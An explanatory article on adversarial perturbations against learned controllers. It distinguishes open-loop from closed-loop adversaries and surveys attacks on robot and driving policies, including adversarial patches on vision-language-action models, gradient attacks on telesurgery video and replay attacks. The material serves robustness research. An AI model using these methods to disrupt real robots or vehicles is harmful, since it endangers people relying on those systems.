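# Open-loop and closed-loop adversarial perturbations against learned controllers

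## What is a learned controller, and where can an adversary disturb it?

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained function, usually a neural network, that runs a physical or simulated system by repeatedly observing it and choosing actions. An adversarial perturbation is a change made deliberately to worsen the controller's performance. It can alter the controller's observations, its commands, or the motion of the system itself. An open-loop adversary chooses the whole perturbation before the run begins, while a closed-loop adversary chooses it step by step, using what it has observed of the run so far. The names come from control engineering, where an open-loop control is a function of time alone and a closed-loop control depends on the state of the system.

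### The feedback loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant, such as a robot, drone or car. Its state is everything about it that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of each joint. Sensors turn the state into an observation, which is usually incomplete. A camera, for example, does not show what is behind a box. The policy maps the observation to an action, such as a motor torque. The action and any outside forces move the plant into a new state, the designer's scoring rule assigns a reward or cost to that step, and the loop repeats from the new state. Performance is measured by the total reward or cost over the run, often with later steps weighted less than early ones.

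The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state already contains all the information from the past that would help predict the future. If the policy receives only observations rather than the state itself, the process is partially observable. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses this version as its general model because it fits most real controllers.

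A plant whose state is a single number shows the loop at its barest, and it will serve for the worked examples from here on:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state, say a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and u(t) is the action. The last term, w(t), is the disturbance, a perturbation that acts on the plant's motion, like a gust of wind. The goal is to keep x near zero. Without control the plant runs away: a deviation of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and after ten steps it has passed 6. The policy u = −0.3x reads the state exactly and pushes back with three tenths of it, which leaves

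x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t)

With no disturbance, a deviation of 1 now shrinks to about 0.35 in ten steps. The adversary can pick any w(t) between −1 and 1. This policy has one adjustable number, the −0.3, while a neural network may have billions, but the loop around it is the same.

### How policies are trained and what they drive

There are two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the expected total reward. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task and the algorithm trains the policy to produce the action the demonstrator took in each situation. For example, Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network* describes how Mercedes-Benz employees used teleoperation to pass on their production know-how to an earlier generation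 of Apollo humanoid robots.

The successor of those robots is a fair example of what learned controllers do in late 2026. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such a model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apollo 2 humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 worked on live production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took loose metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, with a 96% success rate. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that the training combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials that another model generated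 from filmed scenes.

### Where an adversary can enter

The most studied entry point is the observation. The adversary alters the sensor reading before it reaches the policy, for instance by adding noise to a camera image or sticking a printed patch on a road sign. This leaves the plant unchanged. Schott and colleagues point out that such a change affects the rest of the run only if it leads the policy to choose a different action.

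An adversary can also alter the action after the policy has chosen it. In Schott and colleagues' driving example, the policy chooses a steering angle α and the car receives α + ε. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two standard formulations. In one, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with a fixed probability at each step, while in the other, the plant always receives a blend of the two actions. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, so images and commands have to cross a network on every pass through the loop, and either could in principle be altered on the way.

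The third entry point is a force on the plant, the w(t) of the scalar example. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces this line of work to Morimoto and Doya in 2005 and Pinto and colleagues in 2017. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the 2017 version, in which a second policy applies forces that depend on the current state while the first tries to keep working. A force changes the next state directly, whatever the policy observes, so it always alters the rest of the run to some degree.

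Finally, the adversary may be another agent in the same environment, such as a second car or an opponent in a game, that disturbs the controller only by behaving awkwardly. Gleave and colleagues showed that an adversarial player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, can defeat a well-trained opponent. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) notes that the attack worked even on victims trained by self-play to withstand opponents.

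In the scalar plant, a disturbance at any of the first three entry points is equivalent to a force on the plant, up to a constant factor. If the sensor reads x + d instead of x, the policy applies −0.3(x + d), and the plant moves to 0.9x − 0.3d + w. A sensor error of 1 therefore changes the next state by as much as a force of 0.3, and an action error of 1 changes it by as much as a force of 1. When the policy is a neural network, no fixed factor converts sensor error into force. A tiny change in the image may leave the action unchanged or flip it from left to right, and much of the research on observation attacks is a search for the changes that flip it.

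Adversaries can also tamper with training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, actions, rewards and the policy itself. Corrupting the reward during training can make the policy learn the wrong thing, but corrupting it afterward has no effect because a finished controller no longer uses the reward. The subject here is finished controllers.

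### Budgets and access

An adversary with no limits can easily make the controller fail. If it held the scalar plant's sensor reading at zero, the policy would never act and any deviation would grow by 20% per step. A meaningful robustness claim therefore specifies a budget, which is a limit on the perturbation's size as measured by some norm.

Suppose a policy reads three sensors. One adversary shifts all three readings by 0.1, and another shifts only one reading, by 0.3. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, which is 0.1 for the first adversary and 0.3 for the second. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 0.3 for both. The L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length, is about 0.17 for the first and 0.3 for the second. A limit of 0.1 in L∞ would allow only the first perturbation, while a limit of 0.3 in L1 would allow both, so robustness figures that use different norms are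 not directly comparable.

The budget may also apply either to each step or to the whole run. The scalar example has a per-step budget, |w(t)| ≤ 1. If instead the squares of all the pushes had to sum to at most 4, the adversary could push with force 1 four times or with force 2 once, and it would also have to choose when to push.

The adversary's knowledge matters as much as what it may change. A white-box adversary has the policy's architecture and parameters, so it can calculate which small change to the input changes the output most. A black-box adversary lacks these, but it can query the policy and observe its outputs, or train a substitute policy on the same task, attack that, and hope the perturbation also works on the original. Knowing the policy is separate from observing the live run. A white-box adversary may still have to choose its perturbation in advance, while a black-box adversary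 may be able to react to every move the robot makes.

### The first attacks, in 2017

Work on attacking trained policies grew quickly after Huang, Papernot and colleagues published *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* in February 2017. Researchers already knew that changes too small for a person to notice could fool image classifiers. Huang and colleagues tested whether the same held for policies trained on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each pairing of game and algorithm, they attacked up to three of the best policies, used the policy's gradient to compute a perturbation for each input, and averaged the score over ten runs.

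Each policy's input was the last four frames of the game at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. In many cases an L∞ budget of 0.001 was enough to cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can represent, so converting the altered frames to that format makes them identical to the originals. An attacker would therefore have to change the values after the image has been converted into the policy's input, and could not do it by altering the picture on a screen. A matching L1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white, and it generally did the most damage. In Pong, the best L1 perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one.

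DQN policies were the most fragile, but none of the three algorithms protected against the attacks. Huang and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, computing the perturbation on one policy and applying it to another trained for the same game. These attacks did less damage when the two policies were trained from different random starting points, and less still when they were trained with different algorithms, but the damage remained substantial in most games. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with first showing DQN's weakness, but Huang and colleagues describe that work as an attack on training.

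By 2022 researchers were also using reinforcement learning to train the attacker, and in 2023 Korkmaz found that even policies built to be robust were still vulnerable to some perturbations, according to the history in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025). Much of the newest work has moved from Atari to vision-language-action models. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) lists at least six named defences for these models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) studies a single physical patch that transfers between different kinds of robot policy. The attacker chooses which object to disrupt by where they place the patch.

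### Why an error in a loop is different

A controller's mistake moves the plant and so affects every later observation, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. In the scalar example, a single disturbance of w = 1 moves the state from 0 to 1, after which it decays to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. The sum of these deviations approaches 10 as the run gets longer.

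The scalar plant always drifts back, but when a robot knocks a cup off the table, the system does not return to its earlier state on its own. If the robot's policy was trained by imitation, the demonstrations may also contain few examples of the new situation. The policy is then more likely to err again, which takes it further from its training data.

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how lasting the damage can be. They put an adversarial patch covering about 5% of the image into the camera views of OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy, during simulated manipulation tasks. They then removed the patch and let the policy continue with clean images for the time remaining. When they removed the patch as soon as it measurably changed the robot's actions, 77.9% of episodes still succeeded, but only 36.2% did when they removed it after two more seconds of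 attack.

Wu and colleagues tested whether any two seconds of bad movement would have done as much harm as the patch. They ran the same tasks with errors as large as those the patch had caused. When the errors were in random directions, 89.9% of episodes recovered, and when they pushed steadily in one direction, 87.0% did. A patch of random pixels that blocked the same part of the view left 95.7% recoverable. So neither the size of the errors nor their persistence accounts for most of the harm, and the patch must have been steering the robot into states that were unusually hard to recover from. These were simulations with a digital patch, and a printed one seen from changing angles might do less harm. The patch was a fixed image, computed beforehand and held at one place in the picture throughout. It did not react to the robot, but the feedback loop turned it into a different sequence of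 errors in each run.

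## What is the difference between an open-loop and a closed-loop adversary?

Let h(t) stand for everything the adversary has observed of the run up to step t. The two kinds of adversary differ in whether h(t) enters the rule that produces the perturbation:

Open-loop: w(t) = f(t)

Closed-loop: w(t) = g(t, h(t))

Here w can be a change to the sensors or the actions, or a force on the plant. Either adversary may use what it knows before the run starts, including the policy's parameters and the starting state, to choose f or g. An open-loop adversary may also pick its sequence at random, provided that nothing in the run affects the random choice.

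One way to tell an open-loop adversary from a closed-loop one is to change the plant's starting state. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), with the lane centre at x = 0. The open-loop adversary always pushes with w = 1, while the closed-loop adversary pushes away from the lane centre, with w = 1 when x is positive and w = −1 when x is negative. From x = 0.5, both push with 1 and move the plant to 1.45. From x = −0.5, the open-loop adversary still pushes with 1 and moves the plant to 0.55, while the closed-loop adversary pushes with −1 and moves it to −1.45.

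Both f and g can be fully specified before the run, so an adversary that fixes its whole strategy in advance may still be closed-loop. An open-loop adversary must fix the perturbation itself in advance. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) study a player who picks an action in each round and suffers a loss that an adversary determines. They define the adversary as preparing all its loss functions before the first round, which does not weaken it, because each function takes the player's past actions as an input.

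Game theorists apply the same two terms to whole games. In an open-loop model, players cannot observe how their opponents play, while in a closed-loop model everyone knows all past play. Open-loop models are easier to solve, so theorists sometimes use them even where a closed-loop model is more accurate. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008; first published in 1988) investigates when the two models have approximately the same equilibria, meaning outcomes from which no player gains by deviating alone. One might expect the equilibria to be similar when every player is small, since nobody has much reason to react to one small player's deviation. A single adversary facing a single controller is far from that case. The adversarial setting also differs from an open-loop game, in which neither side observes the other, because a learned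 controller reads its sensors at every step whichever kind of adversary it faces.

### The ladder of information

Several kinds of adversary fall between one that follows a fixed pattern and one that has complete knowledge of the run. All the examples in this table use the scalar plant with its limit of |w(t)| ≤ 1.

| Information | What w(t) may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant pattern | Nothing | w(t) = 1 |
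| Timed sequence | The time t | w(t) = 1 on even steps, −1 on odd steps |
| Delayed or partial observation | t and some of the past readings | w(t) = the sign of x(t−3) |
| Full state feedback | t and all states up to x(t) | w(t) = the sign of x(t) |
| Sight of the current action | All of that and u(t) | w(t) = −u(t), which cancels the correction |
| Clairvoyance | All of that and future random events | A push timed to meet a gust that has not yet come |

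The first two rows of the table are open-loop and the rest are closed-loop. An adversary can always ignore extra information, so with the same budget, the most harm it can do never decreases from one row to the next. Whether it increases depends on the system.

Timing alone can greatly change the effect of an open-loop adversary. Suppose the designer replaces u = −0.3x with u = −2.1x, a policy that overcorrects. The plant then follows x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + w(t) and swings from side to side as it settles. A constant open-loop push of 1 partly cancels its own effect, and x settles at about 0.53. An open-loop push that alternates between 1 and −1 reinforces each swing, and the size of the swings approaches 10. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) applies the same idea to a neural-network policy. It estimates whether a push at each step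 would raise or lower the chosen state variable at the final time T, and sets the sign of the push accordingly.

Partial observation ranges from one stale position reading to everything except a single hidden variable. The attacker in *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks* (2022) has no access to the victim's internal state. It injects signals into analogue sensors while inferring the system's response from physical signals it can measure from outside, so it is itself a controller with imperfect sensors.

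Adversaries also differ in how much of the past they use, independently of how much of the present they see. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si et al., 2023) defines three types of adversary, each of which chooses the probabilities of the next state. A history-dependent adversary may use the entire run so far. A Markov adversary uses only the time and the current state and action, and a time-homogeneous adversary applies the same rule to the current state and action at every step. The time-homogeneous type suits a simulator that is wrong in a fixed way, such as one that gives a robot's arm too little friction. If the real system has hidden variables that the simulator lacks, a history-dependent adversary is the better model, because the system's behaviour will seem to the controller to depend on the past.

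In these definitions, the adversary's history at step t already includes the controller's action at step t. Wang and colleagues use a warehouse example to show why a modeller might want to withhold that action from the adversary. The manager orders stock, and the adversary then sets the distribution of the day's demand. If the adversary can respond to the order, it can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, which real customers are unlikely to do. Letting demand depend only on the stock already in the warehouse gives a weaker and more plausible adversary. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) also restricts the controller, which cannot directly use the adversary's realised move when deciding.

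Seeing the current action helps an adversary only if it can't already work the action out, either because the policy chooses its actions partly at random or because the adversary doesn't know the policy. If the adversary knows that the policy is u = −0.3x, for example, it can calculate u from x. Clairvoyance likewise helps only if future events are partly random. No real attacker is clairvoyant, but the damage a clairvoyant adversary could do is an upper limit on the damage any real one could do.

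### Knowing, reading and altering

What an adversary needs in order to act is easier to see if its resources are kept apart. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe attacks on networked control systems along three dimensions. One is prior knowledge of the plant, the controller and the alarm system. Another, which they call disclosure, is the ability to read sensor and actuator signals during the attack. The last, disruption, is the ability to alter those signals or to act on the plant physically. They write the attack at step k as

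a(k) = g(K, I(k))

where K is the prior knowledge and I(k) is the data gathered so far. When I(k) stays empty, the attack is open-loop, however large K may be.

Their examples combine the dimensions in different ways. An eavesdropper reads signals but alters nothing. In the denial-of-service attack they analyse, the adversary blocks sensor messages at random, without needing a model of the system or reading the messages. In a bias injection attack, it adds an error that gradually approaches a constant value, which requires some knowledge of the model but no live data. The zero-dynamics attack, in which the adversary adds a term of the form gν^k to the actuator commands, requires the most knowledge of these. The direction g and the growth factor ν are properties of the plant, so the adversary must know the plant's dynamics exactly, but it needs to know nothing about the controller. If ν has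 a magnitude greater than 1, the attack grows geometrically. It is still a function of time alone, and Teixeira and colleagues class it as open-loop. Avoiding detection can require more knowledge or access than causing damage.

Four disturbances that a learned controller might meet fall in quite different parts of this space:

| Source | Prior knowledge | What it reads during the run | What it alters | Kind |
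|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | None | Nothing | The plant's motion | Open-loop |
| Printed patch | Often the policy's parameters, or a substitute policy | Nothing | The camera image | Open-loop |
| Network intruder | Anything from none to complete | The channels it can tap | The channels it can write to | Either |
| Hostile driver | A rough idea of how the car responds | The positions and speeds of nearby cars | Its own car's path, and so the traffic around the controller | Closed-loop |

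The hostile driver doesn't quite fit the original scheme, because Teixeira and colleagues define disclosure as access to data channels and a driver taps none. Watching the other car through a windscreen serves the same purpose, so it makes sense to count any observation of the live run as disclosure. Wind has no intentions, but it belongs in the table as a limiting case.

The intruder's row covers the widest range because intruders can have different kinds of network access. An intruder with only write access can add a prepared signal, while one that can also read may choose each change from the latest data. Teixeira and colleagues place Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly disrupted an industrial control system, among the better-resourced attackers because it could both record and manipulate data and its design suggests considerable knowledge of the target.

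### Five similar distinctions

White-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows about the policy. In Teixeira and colleagues' terms, they are positions on the knowledge axis, while open-loop and closed-loop depend on the reading axis. The search method in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) combines black-box access to the policy with an open-loop attack, which is an unfamiliar pairing. It treats the policy as a black box that returns an action for any sensor reading, and looks for a starting state, a disturbance sequence and a sensor-noise sequence that together make the system unsafe. It makes all its queries before the run, so the resulting test case is open-loop. A hostile driver is closed-loop because they watch every move, even though they know little about the policy, while the zero-dynamics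 attacker is open-loop because it observes nothing during the run, even though it knows the plant perfectly.

"Adaptive attack" is probably the most misleading term for a newcomer, because it sounds like a synonym for closed-loop. In machine-learning security, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of whose designers had tried to run adaptive evaluations, and concluded that such attacks always need tuning to the particular defence. An adaptive attack can be entirely open-loop, as when an attacker learns that a robot blurs its camera images and prints a patch designed to survive the blur. If the attacker instead computes a new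 perturbation for every frame but overlooks the blur, the attack is closed-loop but not adaptive. Usage varies even within security research, and *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which concerns language models that look up documents, notes that its own literature uses the term loosely.

A greedy adversary maximises some immediate effect, such as the change in the next action, while a farsighted one plans for the whole run. These terms describe the adversary's goal, and an adversary with either goal can be open-loop or closed-loop. The timed sequence aimed at a state at time T is open-loop and farsighted. A universal pattern that maximises the average change in action over a set of images is open-loop and greedy. An adversary that computes a new perturbation for each frame to change the current action is closed-loop and greedy. Pinto and colleagues' second policy, trained to lower a robot's total reward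 by pushing it, is closed-loop and farsighted.

In research on self-driving cars, "open-loop" and "closed-loop" usually describe how a driving policy is tested. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines open-loop evaluation as a test on fixed scenarios in which the model's actions do not affect future states. The policy proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the next scene comes from the recording whatever path it proposed. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator carries out the policy's decisions and produces the scenes that follow. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that an open-loop test scores the policy on situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it on situations that the policy itself got into.

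Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a planned path's distance from the recorded one and the closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be perfect agreement). A newer open-loop score that accounts for collisions and progress matched closed-loop results much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Even so, one very cautious system ranked third on that score but fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalises driving too slowly. Testing an attack only on recorded scenes may therefore show that it changes the planned path without showing whether the car would have crashed.

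A test and the adversary in it can be of different types. Wu and colleagues tested an open-loop adversary, their fixed patch, in closed-loop simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses a hybrid test in which a simulator generates the tested car's view but all other vehicles follow recorded paths. If one of those recordings came from an aggressive driver, that driver would have been closed-loop during the recording but would be open-loop in the test, because the replayed car can't respond to anything.

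The closest parallel to this distinction is in the theory of online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next. In *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) define an oblivious adversary as one that constructs the whole request sequence in advance, knowing the algorithm but none of its moves. An adaptive adversary bases each request on the algorithm's earlier answers. These definitions match open-loop and closed-loop adversaries almost exactly, including their equal strength against a deterministic algorithm, whose answers the adversary can predict. The paper also splits adaptive adversaries into online and offline types, according to when the adversary must serve its own requests. That split has no counterpart here, because someone attacking a robot has no requests to serve.

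The online-learning terms "oblivious" and "adaptive" correspond less exactly to open-loop and closed-loop. Arora and colleagues call an adversary oblivious if the loss in each round depends only on the player's action in that round, and m-memory-bounded if it also depends on the previous m actions. By that definition, a fixed disturbance acting on the scalar plant would count as adaptive, because the cost at step t depends on x(t), which depends on every earlier action. Their example of a 1-memory-bounded adversary is the friction cost of switching from one action to another. In control theory, this kind of memory is part of the plant, so an adversary is closed-loop only if its own choices depend on the run.

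### Hard cases

Three cases in an experiment on surgical robots are easy to misclassify. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies to move a piece of foam and to insert a surgical needle into artificial tissue. They then acted as an intruder who could alter the video before it reached the policy but could not command the robot directly.

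One open-loop attack uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the intruder computes before deployment from the policy's weights and training images, then adds to every live frame. The altered image changes from frame to frame only because the original image does. The intruder needs to write to the video stream but doesn't need to read it.

In another, the intruder takes each frame as it arrives and uses the policy's gradient to search for the perturbation that will change the action most, or push it in a chosen direction. This attack is closed-loop because a different frame would produce a different perturbation, even though the attack has no memory and does not account for later frames. It requires the weights, the live observation and the ability to alter the frame in time. Altering the frame in time can be very hard. Just to disrupt the foam task, Jin and colleagues needed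 about 84 milliseconds per observation for one type of policy, more than three seconds for another and 4.6 seconds for a third. If the robot kept moving during the calculation, an intruder that slow would be working from old images and would belong in the row for delayed observation.

The remaining attack replaces the search with a small generator network. The intruder trains the network beforehand on the policy's weights and data, then runs it on each live frame, which took 4 to 8 milliseconds in the same tests. Jin and colleagues describe it as intermediate between the other two methods, which is true of its computing time. But it belongs with the gradient attack in the information it uses during the run, because the frozen network is a rule g written in advance whose output depends on what the camera currently sees.

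A printed patch on a road sign is open-loop, even though it looks larger and sharper to the camera as a car approaches, because the attacker fixed the print and its placement beforehand. Similarly, the force of a steady wind on a drone depends on the drone's speed, but the wind itself doesn't respond to the drone. The classification depends on whether the variable the adversary controls, here the ink on the sign, responds to the system under attack. A screen in place of the print would also be open-loop if it ran on a timer, but closed-loop if a sensor changed the picture as the car approached. The printed patch requires physical access to the scene and usually some knowledge of the policy or a substitute for it, and the reactive screen also requires a view of the car.

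An adversary may plan several steps ahead, carry out part of the plan, then observe the state again and replan. This makes it closed-loop, though some of its actions rely on old information. If it replans every five steps, its pushes at steps 5 to 9 all depend on the state at step 5, so its information is between zero and four steps old. Replanning at every step gives it full state feedback, while making a single plan for the whole run makes it open-loop. An adversary that spreads its calculations over the run without observing what the plant has done is still open-loop. Planning ahead requires a model of the plant and the policy, though the model can be approximate.

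A replay attack, which plays back a recorded sensor signal, is the hardest to classify as open-loop or closed-loop. Teixeira and colleagues divide it into two phases. The intruder first records the sensor and control signals without changing anything, then feeds the recording to the controller while, in their scenario, also disturbing the plant physically. They cite an experiment on an irrigation system and one of Stuxnet's modes of operation as examples. During playback, the intruder replaces the current sensor value without having to read it. The attack can still seem to depend on live data because, in their equations, the error added to the sensor signal is the old reading minus the current one.

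If the intruder plays back a recording from the day before, the attack is open-loop. If the intruder makes the recording early in the same run, the attack is closed-loop because the playback depends on that run, but it uses no information from after the recording ends. From then on it behaves like any other timed sequence. The intruder needs no model of the plant for the playback itself, but must be able to read the channels first and write to them later. A budget can make the attack closed-loop throughout. For example, if the false reading may differ from the true one by at most 0.1, the intruder has to keep checking the true reading to stay within the limit.

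## When does seeing the live state make an adversary stronger?

Seeing the live state helps an adversary only if the run can differ from what the adversary expected. If the adversary can calculate the whole run beforehand, the best perturbation fixed in advance does exactly as much damage as the best rule that reacts to the state.

### Rehearsing the run

Suppose the plant follows x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), w(t)) and the policy is u(t) = π(x(t)). The adversary knows F, π and the starting state x(0), and none of them involves chance. Take any closed-loop rule g that stays within the budget. The adversary can turn it into an open-loop sequence in three steps:

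1. Before the run, apply the rule to x(0) to get the first perturbation and the policy to x(0) to get the first action. F then gives x(1).
2. Do the same from x(1), then x(2), and so on to the last step, writing down every perturbation.
3. In the real run, apply the written sequence and ignore the plant.

The real run matches the rehearsal at every step. Both begin at x(0). If they agree at step t, the policy chooses the same action in both, and the next perturbation in the sequence is the one g would have produced, so they also agree at step t+1. The damage and the perturbations are therefore the same in both, so the sequence stays within any budget that the rule met.

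Every closed-loop adversary thus has an open-loop counterpart that does equal damage. The reverse also holds, because a closed-loop adversary can ignore what it observes and apply a preset sequence of perturbations. The worst open-loop and closed-loop adversaries are therefore equally harmful.

The argument also covers perturbations of sensors or actions, and policies with internal memory, because the adversary can simulate the memory along with everything else. Choosing perturbations at random doesn't give a closed-loop adversary an advantage either. Its average damage is no greater than the damage in its most damaging run, and the open-loop adversary can replay the perturbations from that run.

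For the same reason, Ben-David and colleagues' oblivious and adaptive adversaries are equally strong against a deterministic algorithm. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to the controller. When the state evolves deterministically, the actions alone determine its path, so the best sequence of actions chosen in advance is a good enough benchmark.

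The proof has five premises, each of which can fail separately: the adversary knows the starting state, no noise acts on the plant, the policy doesn't randomise, the adversary's model is correct, and the adversary can foresee any change to the policy.

A random start is the mildest case in which seeing the state helps the adversary. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1, starts at +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the adversary's score is the square of the state after two steps. The best an open-loop adversary can do is choose w = 1 at both steps, which takes the state to 2.71 from one start and 1.09 from the other, for an average score of 4.27. An adversary that sees the start can push away from zero and score 7.34 in both cases. It only needs to see the start, because the rest of the run is predictable from there.

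### A random push

Process noise, meaning random forces that neither side chooses, makes watching the live state useful for longer. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) explains that open-loop control is difficult under uncertainty because a sequence of decisions no longer leads to a single path of states. A rehearsal therefore covers only one of the possible runs.

In this example, the same plant starts at x = 0. During the first step, a random push of +2 or −2, each equally likely, acts on it along with the adversary's push. The score is again the square of the state after two steps.

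| Adversary | Final state if the random push is +2 | Final state if it is −2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 3.7 | 0.1 | 6.85 |
| Closed-loop | 3.7 | −1.9 | 8.65 |
| Clairvoyant | 3.7 | −3.7 | 13.69 |

The open-loop adversary pushes with 1 both times. Half the time the random push opposes it, and the plant ends almost at the centre. The closed-loop adversary makes the same first push, because it has nothing to react to yet. It then reads the state, which is 3 or −1, and pushes away from the centre. The clairvoyant adversary knows in advance which way the random push will go, so it pushes in that direction from the start. Without the random push, the state goes from 0 to 1 to 1.9, and the open-loop and closed-loop adversaries both score 3.61.

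With weaker noise, the closed-loop adversary would have had no advantage over the open-loop one. A random push of ±0.5 leaves the state at 1.5 or 0.5 after the first step. Both are positive, so the closed-loop adversary pushes with +1 either way, and both adversaries average 3.81. Seeing the state helps only if it would change what the adversary does. For a random push of size s, the closed-loop adversary's lead is zero up to s = 1 and 1.8(s − 1) beyond that.

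The lead also depends on how the tester scores the runs. If the tester took the worse of the two outcomes instead of the average, all three adversaries would score 13.69. If the controller instead fails whenever the final state is more than 2.5 from the centre, the open-loop adversary can cause a failure only half the time. The closed-loop adversary can cause one every time by holding back its first push, waiting for the state to reach 2 or −2, and then pushing it outward to 2.8 from the centre.

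For average damage, the general ordering is

open-loop ≤ closed-loop ≤ clairvoyant

This ordering holds for any plant, policy, noise and budget, because each adversary can carry out every strategy available to the one before it. But it compares only the best adversary of each kind, so a poorly designed closed-loop attack can easily do less damage than a well-planned open-loop sequence.

How much a closed-loop adversary gains also depends on how informative its readings are. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues study this question for controllers. In the standard problem, with a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, a controller with feedback beats the best open-loop sequence by a margin that grows in proportion to the length of the run. They then study a plant whose sensor reading is the action multiplied by the state, plus noise, so a small action gives a reading that is mostly noise.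 If the readings carry too little information, no controller can beat the best open-loop sequence by more than a constant, however long the run. When the readings carry an intermediate amount of information, a controller that sometimes acts just to get a clearer reading gains a growing advantage, while one that always acts on its best estimate does not.

These theorems are about lowering a cost, so they don't directly apply to an adversary that wants to raise it. But an intruder who can infer the state only by disturbing the plant probably faces a similar trade-off between doing damage and learning how to do it.

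### A controller that tosses a coin

A controller can create uncertainty by choosing its actions partly at random. Suppose it must play u = +1 or u = −1, and the adversary picks w between −1 and 1 to maximize the cost (u + w)². If the controller always plays +1, the adversary plays w = 1 and the cost is 4, whether or not the adversary can see u. If the controller chooses u by tossing a fair coin, an adversary that can't see u causes an average cost of 1 + w², which is at most 2. An adversary that sees u before choosing can set w = u and still cause a cost of 4.

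Many adversaries can see past actions but not the current one. How much they gain depends on how often the controller tosses the coin. If it makes a fresh toss in each of ten rounds, past actions don't help predict the next one, and the adversary's total averages 20. If it tosses once and keeps the result, the adversary averages 2 in the first round and gets 4 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 38. On a real plant, each random action moves the state, so even with fresh tosses, an adversary that reads the state can exploit the coin just as it exploited the random push.

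An older example comes from computer memory. In *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026), a cache holds one of two pages, and the algorithm chooses at random which to keep after each request for the missing one. An adversary that can see the cache forces a miss every time by requesting the missing page, while one that can't see it has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all n requests miss, or about one in a thousand for ten requests.

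Ben-David and colleagues describe the same effect in larger caches. With room for K pages, an adversary can force any deterministic algorithm to incur K times as many cache misses as the best schedule in hindsight. The best randomised algorithm limits an oblivious adversary, one that fixes its requests in advance, to a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. With room for 100 pages, the two factors are 100 and about 5.2. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of online problems, randomising does not help against the strongest kind of adaptive adversary.

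An adversary may need to react in one particular way to cancel the benefit of randomisation. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (Baligács, Hazła and Volk, 2026) studies an agent that must visit every point on a ring and return, learning the length of each link only when it reaches one end of that link. In the worst case, the best deterministic method travels 1.366 times the shortest possible distance. The paper's randomised method averages at most 1.314 times that distance if the adversary fixes the ring in advance.

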